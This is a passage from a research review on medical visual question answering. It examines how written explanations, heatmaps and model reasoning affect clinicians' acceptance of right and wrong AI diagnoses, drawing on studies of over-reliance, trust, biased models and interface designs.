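Better descriptions may be possible for features of the image itself. Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma-27B describe 100 features from each of two image encoders, then had a separate run of the same model pick the right description out of five. It picked the right one for 70 features of one encoder and 83 of the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. But they tested only the 100 most consistent features from each encoder, no clinician checked the descriptions, and the dataset excluded images of disease. The features captured things like the organ and the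 type of scan, which help little in deciding whether a patient has a pneumothorax.

For the patient with the chest drain, an auditor would need one feature that responds to drains in the image even when no text mentions them, and another that responds to the lung edge. The auditor could then remove each feature in turn and see which removal changed the "yes". Covering the drain on the X-ray would be an independent check. Feature 3818 concerns the wording of the question, and none of these studies has found and tested image features in this way for a medical VQA system.

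The work also requires the model's weights and a suitable autoencoder. Google has published autoencoders for Gemma, but for most other models an auditor would have to train one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did so with 3,000 X-ray studies per model, which a research group could manage but most hospitals could not. For a closed product, only the company or an auditor with its permission could look for features. A hospital can still ask the same question in several wordings and record how often the answer changes. A doctor who gets both "yes" and "no" for the same X-ray then knows not to rely on either answer.

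## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A doctor who gets an answer from a medical VQA system has to accept or reject it. An explanation helps if the doctor then accepts more of the right answers or rejects more of the wrong ones. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether this happens. In the experiments below, clinicians received suggestions from image classifiers, simulated systems or, in the case closest to medical VQA, a general VLM that had answered in advance. None of the clinicians asked a medical VQA system their own questions.

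### Accepting right and wrong answers

Suppose a system answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" for 100 patients and gets 70 right. A doctor reviews the answers without explanations and later reviews a similar set with explanations.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 65 | 77 |
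| With explanations | 60 of 70 | 16 of 30 | 76 | 74 |

With explanations, the doctor accepts 11 more answers and would probably report more trust in the system, but makes three more mistakes. Most of the extra agreement is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice.

If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the doctor accepts and $w$ the share of wrong answers that the doctor accepts, then

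$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-w)$$

In the example, explanations raise $a$ from 0.80 to 0.86 and $w$ from 0.30 to 0.53. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same changes would improve the doctor's accuracy by almost three points. An experiment's result therefore depends on how often its advice is wrong, and a hospital needs to know both acceptance rates to apply the result to its own system. For open questions, the formula overestimates the doctor's accuracy, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

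Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which all the diagnostic advice was correct. With $p = 1$, the second term disappears, so anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will seem to improve their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

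### Trust is a poor substitute

Many researchers have measured trust instead. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023, seven of them on medical images. Of those seven, four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. The largest of the four positive studies asked 295 physicians in Taiwan to rate their willingness to use explainable systems. In another, 70% of the participating pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Neither result shows whether these people would have noticed a wrong answer.

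Trust and accuracy can also change separately. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 doctors saw X-rays with or without marks that explained the advice. The marks made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but had little effect on anyone's trust.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a user study on cancer staging, readers most trusted the explanation that followed clinical reasoning. Another type let them verify individual lesions and helped them find local errors. A third, more abstract type often undermined trust. Readers lost confidence when it revealed errors in the system's overall decision-making, which is a good result for a safety check.

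*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a correlation of only 0.087 between clinicians' trust in the system and the overlap between its reasons and theirs, in cases where they agreed with its diagnosis. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap accounts for very little of the variation in trust.

Developers of imaging systems rarely study clinicians. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, of which only one evaluated explanations with clinicians in mind. Radiologists or other experts had not assessed most of the heatmaps. The review is small and does not cover the whole field, but its selection rules favoured work on explanation, fairness and trust, where one would expect more studies of clinicians.

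### Text and heatmaps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of written explanations with heatmaps. Its 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

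The participants believed they were working with four different systems, but the same classifier gave all the advice. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A language component trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the text after receiving the classifier's prediction, much as an answer-first medical VQA system writes its rationale.

Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. If the text was comparatively accurate, they were also 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice than participants without explanations. But when the advice was right and the explanation poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with heatmaps, because they were less likely to reject the advice over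 a flawed text than over a flawed heatmap.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation could be accurate even when the advice was wrong, for example by describing a real shadow that the classifier had mistaken for bleeding in the lungs. Kayser and colleagues found that accurate explanations of wrong advice misled participants, while poor explanations of wrong advice helped them catch the error. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, participants given both text and a heatmap did 6.3 points better than those given no explanation (4.3 in another passage of the paper).

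That gain is hard to obtain in practice because a doctor doesn't know in advance which cases are favourable. The combination would raise overall accuracy only if the system's explanations usually got visibly worse when its answers were wrong. Explanations with the opposite tendency, such as a correct description of the lung edge attached to an answer based on the drain, would make errors harder to catch.

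On average, participants ranked text first and heatmaps last, behind no explanation at all. They judged the heatmap system to be 17% less accurate than the text system, although the radiologists had generally rated the heatmaps more correct. Some of the differences in accuracy lose statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in favourable cases remains significant. The finding that text causes over-reliance is plausible and important, but it needs to be replicated with specialists and with a current VLM.

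### Radiologists with a model's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came closest to testing medical VQA with rationales. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 quiz cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image, and asked for a free-text diagnosis. One group had no help. The other three each saw a different type of answer that GPT-4 produced from the same descriptions and images: a short answer with a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

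Radiologists shown the chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, 9.7 points more accurate than those shown the list and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the short output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors, but the rates at which radiologists followed the advice support only part of this conclusion.

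| GPT-4's output | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Short output | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists shown the chain of thought rejected far more wrong answers than those shown the list, but no more than those shown the short output. The chain of thought's advantage over the short output was that radiologists accepted more right answers. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was flawed (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, flaws should have made them more doubtful, although those cases may have been easier.

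More accurate advice could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with a chain of thought and in 15 with the short output, and that one extra case could make a difference of up to five points. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit. They point out that this removes the cases where the format of the output mattered most.

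The rate for wrong chain-of-thought answers is based on only four cases. The model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so those who saw the chain of thought would have done better on average by accepting all of its answers. Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether they could catch the model's mistakes.

### Whether heatmaps expose a biased model

A heatmap could protect patients by showing clinicians when a system relies on the wrong evidence. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised test of this idea. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They had each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray. Some of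 the AI advice they received came from an ordinary model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The baseline for these changes is the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Although the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, clinicians recovered only 2.3 of the lost percentage points. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

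This result is relevant to faithfulness because the heatmaps did reveal the bias. But a clinician still has to recognise that a highlighted bone or chest drain is a bad reason for the answer and discount the answer.

Other experiments with images are more favourable. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is the share of X-rays with lesions that the radiologists recognised, they must have judged about 77% of healthy X-rays correctly with explanations and 68% without, so the benefit would be fewer false alarms.

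*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, cites a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a system's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

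### Explanations with no model behind them

An explanation can change decisions even when it does not describe any real computation. Between April and September 2022, 220 American doctors, most of them trainees, each judged eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious system called ChestAId. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the relevant areas, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. Radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand.

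When the advice was right, doctors shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those shown typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors shown boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, but did not rate it as significantly more useful. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

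One of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax on the left. When the advice was correct, 144 of 155 doctors got the diagnosis right. When the advice was pneumonia, only 11 of 58 did. All the doctors had opened the X-ray before the advice appeared.

When the advice was right, these boxes helped because they pointed to real evidence, regardless of whether they were faithful. A rise in clinicians' accuracy is therefore not evidence that a system's explanations are faithful.

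### Why text may persuade more than a heatmap

Written explanations provide an interpretation in the language that colleagues use, whereas a heatmap leaves the interpretation to the doctor. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the text also gave details such as size, severity and certainty, as radiology reports do. The researchers suggest that the text's assertive or human-like tone led people to trust it too much.

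Their experiment cannot separate the effects of tone and content, because the text contained information that the heatmaps did not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language increases over-reliance but found no studies that tested this directly. A direct test would keep the medical claims fixed and vary only how confidently the text states them.

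In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants raised concerns about AI systems making errors confidently. One consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's voice reveals uncertainty, while an AI system may state a wrong answer so confidently that a junior doctor feels unable to question it. Generated text may lack this cue to uncertainty, although these are opinions and not measurements of behaviour.

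Fluency alone cannot explain why radiologists follow wrong answers. They followed wrong answers from GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses at least twice as often as those from its chains of thought, although both formats were fluent and similar in length (about 209 and 189 words, respectively). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list makes readers feel that nothing is missing, while a single line of reasoning leaves them free to think of alternatives. If so, a medical VQA system that lists several possible diseases to appear cautious might increase over-reliance.

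### Whether expertise protects

Expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
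|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers lost almost 37 points when the suggestion was wrong. The effect in a hospital may differ, since the readers were responding to a supposedly new product and had just seen it succeed ten times in a row. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, trust in automated systems tends to fall quickly after an error and is hard to restore, so doctors who use a system for a long time could also learn to reject correct answers.

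Experts may also gain less from explanations. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, marks on the X-ray improved the accuracy of doctors without radiology training but did not clearly help radiologists. The neurosurgeons gained little from heatmaps either. This makes sense if explanations mainly help people find signs they can recognise but would have missed. These less experienced doctors also have the most difficulty rejecting a wrong answer.

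### Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

A system could display its confidence so that doctors check doubtful answers more carefully, but this works only if the confidence is calibrated. In the ChestAId experiment, the researchers picked the confidence percentages at random from 65 to 94, regardless of whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only when the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The random percentages therefore affected the two groups differently, but the experiment cannot show what calibrated confidence would do.

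In another design, clinicians record their own reading before they see the system's advice. A doctor who has already recorded "pneumothorax" has to deliberately change that answer to accept "pneumonia". In the ChestAId experiment, opening the X-ray first was not enough, but the doctors did not have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Delaying the advice protects doctors when it is wrong, but may also make it less useful when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis and brought little benefit afterwards.

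Explanations that doctors can check against the image have somewhat better support. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, when the advice was wrong, participants did better with text and a heatmap than with text alone. A heatmap that highlights the wrong place gives the doctor a reason to doubt a convincing sentence. GazeX, a chest X-ray model described in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), also links each finding to a region of the image and lets radiologists verify or edit its suggestions before they complete the report.

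Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe interviews and design sessions with physicians and pharmacists who used explanations in cancer treatment. Some participants skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or slow to read, and others looked to them to confirm what they already thought. The participants and researchers proposed interfaces that challenge the user's assumptions or require confirmation before a decision takes effect, but the researchers did not measure how these interfaces affect errors. In a later study by the same team with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

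Medical VQA lets a doctor check an answer by asking another question, which fixed suggestions do not allow. After a "yes" to pneumothorax, the doctor could ask where the lung edge is and whether the X-ray shows a drain. But a doctor looking for confirmation will tend to ask questions that invite it, and the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones within a conversation. Asking again in a new conversation with different wording would be a more independent check, but it would take time. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants already spent 43 seconds on each X-ray when the advice came with text and a heatmap, compared with 36 seconds with the advice alone.
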